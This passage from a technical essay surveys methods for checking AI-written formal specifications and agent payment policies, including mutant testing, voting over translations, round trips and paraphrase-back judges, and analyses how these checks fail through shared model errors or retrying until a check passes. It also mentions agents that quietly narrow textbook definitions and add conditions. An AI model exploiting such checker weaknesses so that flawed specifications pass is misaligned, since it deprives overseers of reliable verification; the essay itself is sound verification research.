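A mutant is a deliberately damaged copy of a correct program. A good specification should accept the original and reject the mutants. In 2023 Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, turned this into a score for postconditions, which are conditions on a function's result:

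score = mutants that violate the postcondition on at least one test input / all mutants

A cheaper version damages the outputs instead of the program. Huang and colleagues built about 58,000 wrong outputs for 5,002 programs this way, at a cost of about $250, or five cents a program. They list four for the example:

| Input | Wrong output | Original specification | Result must also be in the list | Also −1 for an empty list |
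|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 (the sum) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Score | | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The score depends on which wrong outputs are chosen. Without the last row, the middle version would get a perfect score even though it allows any result for an empty list.

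Endres and colleagues found a trade-off between writing correct postconditions and writing ones that catch bugs. When they asked GPT-4 to describe a function's behaviour fully, 63% of its postconditions accepted all the correct outputs, and these rejected 85% of the mutants on average. When they asked for a simple condition on one aspect of the function, 77% accepted all the correct outputs, but these rejected only 52% of the mutants on average. Almost half of a sample of the simple conditions included a check on the type of the result (that it is a whole number, for example), which nearly always passes and catches little.

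They then tried postconditions on 525 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical faults in Java projects. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the repaired code and failed at least one on the faulty code. The postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12.2%, which is the source of Lahiri's one-in-eight figure. But that total pools 33,600 postconditions from two models and two prompts. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47 bugs, or 9%.

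Later results on the same collection are similar. The small model that Zhang, Wang and Zhai trained caught about 11% of the bugs. Lee and Heo counted methods instead. For 42 of 501 methods, Expecto wrote a specification that accepted the correct behaviour and caught the fault. For another 401, the specification accepted the correct behaviour but missed the fault. None of these studies used a leading model from 2026, so the current rate may well be higher.

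### What 39.5% measures

Dai and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025). Richter and Wehrheim had models write contracts, which set conditions on both inputs and outputs, for 164 short Python tasks. They gave each contract and a correct program to CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its contract. Any such input found within a minute counted as a false alarm. About 81% of GPT-5's contracts raised no false alarms, and 39.5% of those contracts rejected every mutant of the program.

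The paper's text applies the 39.5% to all of GPT-5's contracts, but the table that reports it counts only those without false alarms. If the table is right, about 32% of all the contracts (0.81 × 0.395) passed both tests. The researchers had supplied inputs that expose each mutant, and the 39.5% fell to 29.9% when CrossHair had to find these inputs itself, as it would in practice.

Rejecting every mutant is a strict standard, since half the tasks had 55 or more. Dai and colleagues report that specifications rejected 98.6% of mutants on nearly the same tasks if they had passed a comparison between two separate translations and accepted the correct outputs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 39.5%, because it is a share of mutants and the 39.5% is a share of contracts. A specification with an independent 98.6% chance of rejecting each of 55 mutants would reject all of them only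 46% of the time (0.986⁵⁵). The missed mutants probably cluster in a few bad specifications, which would make perfect scores more common than that.

Yang and colleagues had six models write a total of 984 Rocq specifications of short programs. Of these, 107 accepted every correct example, and all 107 then passed a test for weakness that used ten wrong outputs. The test was lenient, because a specification failed only if a model managed to prove that it accepted a wrong output. The models had also seen a correct program while writing. So weakness may be rare for very short programs when the model has correct code to work from, but someone approving a new policy is not in that situation.

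### Two coherent meanings

All these tests find specifications that are defective whatever the user meant, or that disagree with code somebody already trusts. They can't show which of two coherent specifications matches what the user meant.

Endres and colleagues give the example of a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or remove every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A full specification of either behaviour is free of contradictions, is not vacuous, and rules out trivial programs and every mutant that behaves differently from its own program. The programmer in the example wanted [1, 3, 4], but a tester who trusts a program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] would give the wrong specification a perfect score.

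Applied to the three rules for the Friday invoices, the tests give these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Passes: the policy permits a payment of 900 euros due on 18 December |
| Vacuity | Passes: deleting any of the three rules changes some decision |
| Trivial program | No help: an agent that does nothing complies |
| Mutants | Can't run, because there is no trusted payment program |

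So the tests miss all three flaws. Correcting the reversed date comparison would change the right-hand column only in the first row, where the example would become an invoice that is already due.

These tests would catch some other mistakes. If the translator had left out Rule 3, the gateway would refuse every request for approval, and the exception for approved invoices in Rule 2 could never apply. A vacuity test that takes the agent's earlier actions into account would show that deleting the exception changes nothing. Expecto's pair of solver checks would also catch a policy that refuses or permits everything, as AWS's automated analysis does.

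Suppose the office has an old payment script that works well. It holds invoices until they are due, asks before paying any supplier more than 5,000 euros in total, and never pays the same invoice twice. The policy would refuse the script's payment of an overdue invoice, which reveals the reversed comparison. After correcting that, the tester could damage the script by removing the supplier total or the check for duplicates. The policy would permit the resulting payments, revealing the other two flaws. But if the old script has no check for duplicates, the tester can't remove one, and the policy passes with that omission still in it.

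## Translating the request twice and comparing the results

Testing a policy on damaged programs requires a program that somebody already trusts. If there isn't one, a checker can have the request translated a second time and use a solver to determine whether the two specifications mean the same thing.

The hope is that there are many ways to get a request wrong but only one way to get it right, so two matching translations are probably both right. Let p be the chance that a single translation is right, and let q₁, q₂, … be the chances of each particular wrong meaning. If the translations are independent, the share of matching pairs that are right is

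p² / (p² + q₁² + q₂² + …).

Suppose p, the chance that a translation is right, is 70%. If the other 30% is spread evenly over ten wrong meanings, 98% of matching pairs are right. If all 30% falls on one wrong meaning, only 84% are right. Agreement is therefore strong evidence only if mistakes are spread over many wrong meanings, and decades of evidence show that they often aren't.

### Programs that failed together

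In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write separate versions of a program and choosing each output by a vote among them. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Reliability estimates for such systems assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

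Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests. On two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

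*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found two reasons for the joint failures. Sometimes the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, and sometimes they had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Different errors are less of a problem when a solver compares two specifications, because it considers every input and the specifications will usually disagree on at least one. But a solver can't detect an error that both translations share exactly.

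AI agents also tend to fail on the same tests. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the overlap. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

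Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but the circle mistake was common enough to win some votes.

### Shared errors between language models

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

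Voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a legal benchmark, reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote could not identify which one.

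Multiple-choice questions exaggerate how often wrong answers agree, because they offer only a few wrong answers and some are written to be tempting. A formal language allows endless wrong answers. Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications of the same task, written by the same model, had the same meaning. The average was 25% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and 10% on harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Those rates are lower than for multiple choice, but still high enough that a vote can pick a wrong specification.

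### Eight wrong votes against five right ones

Voting groups the translations that a solver proves equivalent and picks the largest group. It fails on the exercise described earlier, about the last drop in a list. Dai and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash to translate that exercise 30 times. Eight translations were wrong in the same way, accepting −1 for any list, and only five were right, so voting picks the wrong specification.

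Adding more translations would make things worse. If we treat these counts as the model's true probabilities, at most 28% of matching pairs are right (25 out of 25 + 64). For three matching translations the figure is at most 20%, and for ten it is below 1%. Each new translation is drawn from the same probabilities, which favor the same mistake, so a larger sample makes that mistake look more likely to be correct.

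Voting can fail in the same way on security rules. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had Claude Opus 4.6 translate each of 64 rules about cloud resources ten times. All ten translations were equivalent for 44 of the rules. Of the other 20, voting produced a specification that was too weak for 5 and too strong for 7.

In another example, Acar and Goldweber describe a rule that requires logging for all methods in an API Gateway stage. A stage is one deployed version of a web service, and a method is an operation that outside programs can call. Four of the ten translations required every configured method to have logging. Three others also required the stage to have at least one method. The two versions differ only for a stage with no methods, which satisfies the first version because it has no method that lacks logging. AWS treats a stage without logging as a violation,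 so the four translations that accepted an empty stage were too weak.

### Round trips through English

Another way to get a second formula is to translate the first one into English and then formalize that English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model formalized each rule, a fresh call to the same model described the formula in English, and a third call formalized the description without seeing the original rule. A solver then compared the two formulas.

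If they differed, a judge model used all four texts to identify the first step that had gone wrong. The system repaired that step, redid the later ones and compared again, up to three times.

| Rules | Model | Judge | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
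| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports even higher agreement for software requirements, with 135 of 144 in agreement at first and all 144 after one round of repair.

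These percentages measure how often a formula comes back the same after being translated into English and back, not how often it is right. If both of those translations are perfect, the second formula will always match the first, whatever the original request said. As they become more accurate, the check reveals less about whether the request was translated correctly in the first place. For example, the reversed date comparison in the invoice policy would become "pay invoices whose due date is now or later" in English, and then the same reversed comparison again.

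Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that if the first translation drops a clause, the last one can reproduce the omission, and the check will then pass.

A failed round trip is also weak evidence of an error in the specification, because the mistake may have happened on the return trip. When Claude judged its own traffic translations, it blamed the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses. Repairing a later step makes the formulas agree but doesn't change the original specification, so the specifications may have improved less than the increases in the table suggest.

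One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed the round trip were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The four unfaithful ones had minor faults, such as a wrong bound or a missing qualifier. If the round trip had no connection with faithfulness, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in five.

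A larger automatic comparison of the original rules with the English descriptions gives somewhat better support. It flagged a serious change of meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the round trip as for those that passed. That may be because complicated rules cause trouble at every step. The model repeatedly described exceptions as positive rules, and the last step then encoded the opposite of what the law meant.

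### Two languages built from the same pieces

Dai and colleagues' remedy for shared errors is to have the model translate the request into two different formal languages, which software makes up for each task. Both are built on SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes ten ordinary translations of the request. Some or all of them may be wrong.
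2. Software cuts these formulas into fragments and turns each fragment into a single word of a new language. It does this twice, with different cuts, to make two languages. Each language can express all ten formulas, but no formula has the same structure in both.
3. The model translates the original request ten times into each language.
4. Software expands the new words into ordinary logic. It accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

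The condition "if a payment is large, the manager has approved it" might take two words in one language, one for "if a payment is large, then …" and one for "the manager has approved it". It might take three in the other language, which has separate words for "if … then …", "large" and "approved". The software compares the shapes of the formulas and ignores the names of the words, because otherwise the model could repeat the same formula with the words renamed.

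In the example about the last drop in a list, the wrong translations already contained useful fragments, such as the condition that the list drops at a given position. Both languages had the pieces needed to stop a specification from always accepting −1. The model used those pieces in each language, and the solver matched the correct results.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4 mini and on Qwen3.6-Flash with its thinking mode off and on. The table gives the percentage of accepted specifications that were correct, meaning they accepted every correct output tested and rejected every damaged program. A specification didn't count as correct if the solver couldn't decide whether it accepted a correct output.

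| Tasks | Method | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen, thinking off | Qwen, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | No check | 18.3% | 34.9% | 41.8% |
| | Round trip | 23.8% | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| | Vote | 35.6% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| | Two languages | 43.5% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | No check | 8.6% | 19.5% | 28.1% |
| | Round trip | 10.8% | 32.6% | 41.1% |
| | Vote | 26.4% | 43.7% | 57.9% |
| | Two languages | 50.4% | 55.6% | 63.9% |

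Dai and colleagues report gains of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. These are relative increases over the best other method for each model, averaged over the three columns, and equal about 5 and 14 percentage points. Between 31% and 56% of the accepted specifications still failed the tests, depending on the model and the tasks.

The method also leaves most tasks without an answer, on average 70% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. A low acceptance rate was unavoidable because the ten starting translations included a correct one for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, respectively. Voting accepted a specification for 73% and 49%, so many of its choices must have been wrong, which is usually worse than no answer for someone about to enforce a policy.

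This caution makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a method that answers fewer questions, probably the easier ones, will tend to look more accurate. Dai and colleagues also tried a version that split the starting translations into two halves and built one language from each, without requiring different structures. With the same rule for accepting a specification, the share of correct specifications was 15% lower in relative terms, so choosing the languages carefully seems to help.

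It doesn't remove shared errors, though. Among pairs of specifications that were both wrong, the share with the same meaning fell only from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. Knight and Leveson questioned an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, because only the syntax was independent. The same concern applies when one model writes in two languages. Most of the method's wrong acceptances were on tasks where none of the starting translations was right.

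All three configurations used small or fast models, so the results may not hold for leading models. Those models would make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that their mistakes would be more alike.

### Reading a disagreement

When a solver finds that two translations differ, it can usually produce a case that they treat differently. The checker can then see whether the request determines how that case should be treated. If it does, at least one translation is wrong. If it doesn't, the request is ambiguous and only the user can decide.

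In the Friday payments example, if the two translations disagreed about an invoice that isn't due yet, that would suggest a mistake in one of them. The office manager would need to settle a disagreement about three invoices of 2,000 euros from one supplier.

Sometimes the solver runs out of time before deciding whether two formulas are equivalent. This result is inconclusive and shouldn't count as a disagreement.

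Comparing translations into two languages can also reveal an ambiguity that repeated translation into one language nearly hides. One HumanEval+ task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the task description doesn't cover an empty word. When Qwen wrote ordinary formulas, 13 of the 22 valid ones gave "true" for the empty word, and only 2 had the rival meaning, which gives "false". In one of Dai and colleagues' new languages, 8 of 10 translations gave "false", while in the other all 10 gave "true". The model was consistent within each language, so only the comparison showed that someone needed to decide how to treat the empty word.

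Until the user answers, a system may be able to enforce the safest reading. Acar and Goldweber arrange the translations by logical strength instead of counting them. Their system starts from the strongest and moves to a weaker one only if a model agrees that the extra cases the weaker one permits still satisfy the rule. On the 20 disputed cloud rules, it chose the right specification 18 times and one that was too strong twice. In a larger test on 152 disputed statements, the researchers confirmed that at least three choices were too weak. The same model wrote the translations and judged the steps between them, so it could misread a statement the same way in both roles.

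The manager's limit could apply to each invoice, to each supplier, or to all of Friday's payments together. Under each reading, the system has to ask a question whenever it would under the reading before. A cautious system would apply the limit to the Friday total and ask too often until the manager explained what the limit was for.

Other systems try to eliminate the disagreement. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes several models that translate a requirement into temporal logic and use the differences between their formulas to converge on one. The system reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered test sets, after its developers removed nearly half of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Convergence can correct translation mistakes when a requirement is clear, but when it is ambiguous, the models could converge on one reading without anyone asking the user.

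### Why agreement can't reveal an omission

Faithful translations all leave out whatever the user forgot to mention, so ten translations of the manager's request could match and still allow the agent to pay the same invoice twice. Better translators are more likely to produce matching translations that share the same omission.

A translator might add a rule against duplicate payments without being asked. The solver would report a disagreement, and a manager who saw the case would probably want to keep the rule. But if only one of ten translations included the rule, a majority vote would discard it. Acar and Goldweber's method would probably drop it too, since nothing in the request forbids paying an invoice twice.

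## Translating the specification back into plain language

A user who can't read a formula may still be able to check it if somebody first puts it into plain English. This is paraphrase-back, which papers also call back-translation or informalization. Language models can carry out the whole check in two steps:

1. A paraphraser reads the specification, along with any definitions it depends on, and describes in English what it requires.
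2. A judge model compares this description with the user's request and reports any difference in meaning.

The judge receives the user's own words, unlike the solver in the round trips that Amrollahi and colleagues tested, so it has a chance of catching a mistake such as a reversed date comparison.

### A contract that removes the wrong end

The choice that matters most is what the paraphraser gets to read. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, illustrate this with a Dafny method that should remove the front element of an array. Its contract requires a non-empty array `a` and has this condition on the returned array `c`:

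```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, `a[0..k]` is the part of the array from position 0 up to, but not including, position k. For the array [7, 8, 9], the contract requires the result [7, 8], but the user wants [8, 9]. The contract accepts a program that removes the last element and rejects one that removes the first, so it is both too weak and too strong. The correct condition is `a[1..] == c[..]`.

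The condition looks almost right, so a model that has just read "remove the front element" may well misread it as matching the request. Amster and colleagues' tool, also called claimcheck, doesn't show the request to the paraphraser. In their example, the paraphraser wrote that `c` contains every element of `a` except the last. The judge saw this sentence and the request, but not the contract, and reported that the two describe removing elements from opposite ends.

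To measure the effect of this separation, the researchers also ran the tool with the paraphraser able to see the request. Faithful specifications passed at least as often as before, but the share of defective ones that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. We would expect this if the paraphraser had begun to echo the request.

Telling a single model to write its paraphrase before considering the request may be less accurate than using two separate models. Socket's *claimcheck*, a package listing for an earlier version of the tool, gives results for 36 pairs. Two separate models were right 96.3% of the time, and one model with that instruction was right 86.1% of the time, though the trial was too small to be conclusive.

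Specifications often contain pieces of the request, so it is hard to withhold the request completely from the paraphraser. The method above, for example, is still called `remove_front`. The paraphraser correctly reported that the specification used the wrong end despite that name, but it is safer to strip comments and replace descriptive names first.

### 3,234 pairs, a third of them harmless rewrites

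In October 2026 Amster and colleagues published the largest test of the method so far, with 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text. In 362 pairs, the formal text is a Dafny contract for a short textbook program. The others state competition problems as theorems in the proof assistants Lean (1,296), Rocq (656) and Isabelle (920). Of all the pairs, 1,380 are defective, including 182 Dafny pairs that all still pass Dafny's verifier.

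Researchers usually build such a collection by damaging correct pairs. A judge can then score well simply by rejecting any formula that looks edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also edited 1,029 formulas without changing their meaning, for example by adding "and true" to a statement, negating it twice or merging two conditions into one, so a judge that rejects every edited-looking formula gets these pairs wrong. In Dafny and Lean, software proved each rewrite equivalent to its original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules of logic that hold for every statement.

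The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of defective pairs that it flags. Guessing gives about 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the paraphrases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, request and specification together | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One call, plus a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
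| Paraphrase-back, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Paraphrase-back, judge sees only the two English texts | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the second row and the last, because claimcheck's judge gets the same list. In that comparison, paraphrase-back gains 4.2 to 6.0 points.

The gain seems to come from the paraphrase itself. When the researchers removed it from the version in the third row and left the judge's instructions otherwise unchanged, the score fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points, ending below the second row's score in every language. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the list changed the score by less than a point, so the list wasn't simply giving away the answers.

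Oddly, showing the judge the specification as well made it less accurate. It rejected more of the faithful pairs, perhaps because it treated unfamiliar notation as a difference in meaning.

Most of the improvement over the second row also comes from accepting faithful specifications more often. On Lean, paraphrase-back caught 88.4% of defects, fewer than the 95.9% caught by the single call with the list.

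### A better judge needs the paraphrase less

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, using the version in which the judge also sees the specification. Each range below covers the four formal languages.

| Judge | One call | One call with the list | Paraphrase-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7–75.1 | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0 | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 |
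| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6–84.0 | 83.0–88.9 | 83.5–91.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8 | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 |

The paraphrase made DeepSeek a usable judge on Lean and Rocq, where it had been little better than chance. Gemini's results with the paraphrase differed by less than a point in every language from its results with the single call and the list. In this test, choosing a better judge did more than adding a paraphrase, since Gemini in one plain call beat Sonnet with the best form of paraphrase-back on Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

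The researchers didn't test Gemini with only the two English texts, the setup that worked best for Sonnet. That setup might improve Gemini's scores, but they are already near 95 on this collection, so any gain would be small. With a strong judge, the better reason to produce a paraphrase may be that the user can read it too, though how well people judge such texts is a separate question.

### Clover and the danger of retrying

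The Dafny pairs come from an earlier project, *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which checks whether a program, its contract and its English description agree with one another. One of its six checks is paraphrase-back. GPT-4 describes the contract without seeing the original description, and a separate call to GPT-4 decides whether the two descriptions match. GPT-4 writes three descriptions per round, and the check passes if at least one matches the original.

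This check accepted all 60 correct examples but missed many of the damaged ones. There were 60 examples of each kind of damage.

| What the researchers damaged | Rejected, one round | Rejected, if one pass in ten rounds is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The description | 70% | 57% |
| The contract | 40% | 22% |
| The contract and the program | 70% | 45% |
| The contract and the description, both weakened | 40% | 7% |

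(The published table prints two of these figures, 24 out of 60, as 60%.)

Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked details missing from or added to a description unless the two texts it was comparing contradicted each other. All six checks together still rejected every damaged example, in large part because one check translated the description into a new contract and had Dafny compare it with the old one.

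The last column shows what happens when a system retries until a check succeeds. Correct examples all passed the first time, so the extra rounds could not improve their results, but each round gave damaged examples another chance to pass.

*Herald* (2024) describes a system that translates mathematics into Lean. The system makes 128 translations of each statement and counts a success if at least one both compiles and passes paraphrase-back. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports a manual check of translations that had passed through this kind of pipeline. Only 67% were right, far below the judge's figure.

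On claimcheck's Lean pairs, a defective specification has an 11.6% chance of passing. If a translator submits ten defective versions, and each has that chance independently, the chance that at least one passes is 71% (1 − 0.884¹⁰). An approver should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed.

### Why the round trip lost in Mathesis

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared paraphrase-back with a judge that sees both the request and the formula, which Clover did not do, and paraphrase-back performed worse. The comparison used problems from China's university entrance exam, Lean translations written by language models, and human labels. DeepSeek-V3 was used for every role.

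| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase-back | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which obscures the trade-off between them here. The paper is inconsistent about which verdict counts as positive, but most of its discussion makes sense only if "positive" means "faithful". If that is the meaning, the direct judge accepted every faithful translation, but 27% of the translations it accepted were wrong. Paraphrase-back rejected half of the faithful translations, but only 7% of the translations it accepted were wrong, so someone about to enforce a specification might well prefer it despite its lower F1.

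The direct judge's scores are also less impressive than they look. If 73% of the sample was faithful, a judge that accepted everything would get the same scores.

One sentence in the paper supports the opposite reading, in which paraphrase-back missed half the errors and the direct judge missed none.

Several differences could explain why Amster and colleagues got a better result for paraphrase-back. Yu and colleagues told their direct judge to break each problem into components and reason step by step, whereas claimcheck's direct judge could answer only yes or no. Models had actually made the errors in Mathesis, and the sample contained no harmless rewrites that a judge looking for edits could mistake for errors.

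The judge's instructions probably also matter. In an earlier version of claimcheck, they were to be strict and to flag a mismatch if in doubt. In the version used in the October test, the judge's task is to decide whether the two texts express the same guarantee, and the instructions list which differences to ignore. A judge without such guidance may reject a faithful paraphrase because of its wording, which would fit the 50% recall in Mathesis.

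### Comparing clause by clause

Yu and colleagues got their best result, an F1 of 0.92, from a method that doesn't use a paraphrase. A model lists the conditions and conclusions in the problem, and a judge compares each one with the Lean text. The method rejects the translation if there is even one serious mismatch.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines this idea with paraphrase-back in Monty, a tool that formalizes conditions on Java methods. For each request, a model writes five candidate formulas and describes each one in English. The judge checks whether every clause of the request appears in the description, and vice versa, and gives a score from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a full match. Monty averages eight such scores and drops any candidate whose average is below 0.6.

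Liu and colleagues chose this design because models asked only whether two English texts were equivalent reacted too strongly to differences in phrasing. To compare methods, they calculated the chance that a correct candidate scores higher than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Plain paraphrase-back reached 0.610, a direct judge 0.622 and Monty's method 0.659. Without documentation of the Java method, Monty's score fell to 0.618. Going clause by clause helped a little, but no method distinguished correct from incorrect candidates well on this material.

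Monty's overall results look much better, but they aren't due to the paraphrase alone, because Monty also runs the candidates on the Java program and sometimes consults a simulated user. On the main set of 416 tasks, 91.6% of its outputs with the small model Qwen2.5-Coder were correct, compared with 75.0% of the model's first attempts. On 66 conditions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, the share of correct outputs rose only from 54.5% to 61.3% with a larger model, GPT-oss. With Claude Opus 4.8, on a smaller sample of the main tasks, it rose from 90.6% to 92.6%.

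### How much a warning or a pass is worth

How far a user can trust a warning or a pass depends on what share of the specifications were wrong to begin with, as with the judge models that checked textbook translations. On claimcheck's Lean pairs, paraphrase-back flagged 88.4% of the defective specifications. Since the average score was 87.9, it must have accepted about 87.4% of the faithful ones.

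Suppose a checker with these rates examines 1,000 specifications:

| | One in ten is wrong | One in a hundred is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 88 | 9 |
| Faithful but flagged | 113 | 125 |
| Warnings that are real | 44% | 7% |
| Wrong but passed | 12 | 1 |
| Passed specifications that are wrong | 1.5% | 0.13% |

If one specification in ten is wrong, a specification that passes the check has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, and slightly fewer than half of the warnings point to a real error. If only one in a hundred is wrong, 14 out of 15 warnings are false alarms. A user who sees that many false alarms in a row is likely to stop reading the warnings. It helps that claimcheck's judge describes the difference it found, because dismissing a specific complaint takes less work than rechecking a formula.

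The single call with the list caught 95.9% of the defective Lean pairs but accepted only about 70.5% of the faithful ones. By the same calculation, if 100 of 1,000 specifications were wrong, it would pass 4 of the wrong ones and raise 266 false alarms, compared with 12 and 113 for paraphrase-back. Paraphrase-back has the better average score, but the single call might be the better choice for a policy that controls payments.

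### Planted errors and real ones

These rates come mostly from errors that the researchers introduced using rules, and some rules produce very obvious errors. In Isabelle, 92% of the defective statements are negations of the correct statement, and in Rocq 83% are. The Lean pairs are harder because the rules also change a number or replace < with ≤. But nobody proved that each of those edits changed the meaning, so a few pairs labelled defective may be faithful.

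Models also write specifications that cover less than the original without contradicting it. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had AI agents translate a textbook into Lean and examined the errors. One textbook definition introduces three quantities, but the agents defined only one of them. They also added conditions to several theorems, and replaced a theorem about matrices of any size with seven theorems, for sizes 1 to 7. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to overlook this kind of difference.

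In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) planted subtler errors in Lean statements, such as dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". The judge model they used for comparison detected 63.3% of the faulty statements. If paraphrase-back caught only 63.3% of wrong specifications, the share of passing specifications that are wrong would rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, assuming the same false alarm rate as before and that one specification in ten is wrong.

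Meek and colleagues also ran paraphrase-back on their translations. They used a paraphraser and a judge from different developers so that the two would be less likely to miss the same errors, which seems sensible given how often models share errors. In Amster and colleagues' test, paraphrase-back also scored highest with models from two companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 as paraphraser and Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge, but Gemini in both roles scored within about a point of that pair.

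### When both texts are vague

Paraphrase-back can fail because English is less exact than the formula. Liu and colleagues give the example of a method that inserts an element into a list. The request is that, if the position is valid, the inserted element ends up there. One candidate formula wrongly excluded the position at the end of the list. Its paraphrase included the words "less than", and the judge marked it down. Another candidate crashed if the inserted element was null, Java's value for "nothing here". Its paraphrase stated that the element at that position "equals the inserted element". This sounds like the request, so the judge gave it a perfect score, and only a test run exposed the problem.

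The paraphraser therefore has to be precise, even if the result is less elegant. Liu and colleagues instruct theirs to keep every bound, condition and special case, and to write a longer sentence if necessary. A program that follows fixed rules could replace the model. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes one that turns formal mathematics into several human languages. Such a program can't echo the user's request because it works only from the specification, but making its output fluent is still a research problem.

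A precise paraphrase doesn't help much if the request is vague. When Sun and colleagues weakened a contract and its description together, the two often still agreed. With up to ten rounds, paraphrase-back rejected only 4 of the 60 pairs. Amster and colleagues left these examples out of their collection because a matching pair is arguably faithful, even though both texts are wrong. They had a point, since the check compares the specification with the request, not with what the user meant.

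### The invoice policy in English

The policy for the Friday payments has comments such as "pay invoices that are due", which repeat the manager's wording. A paraphraser that reads them could copy the phrase and hide the reversed date. With the comments removed, a careful paraphrase might be:

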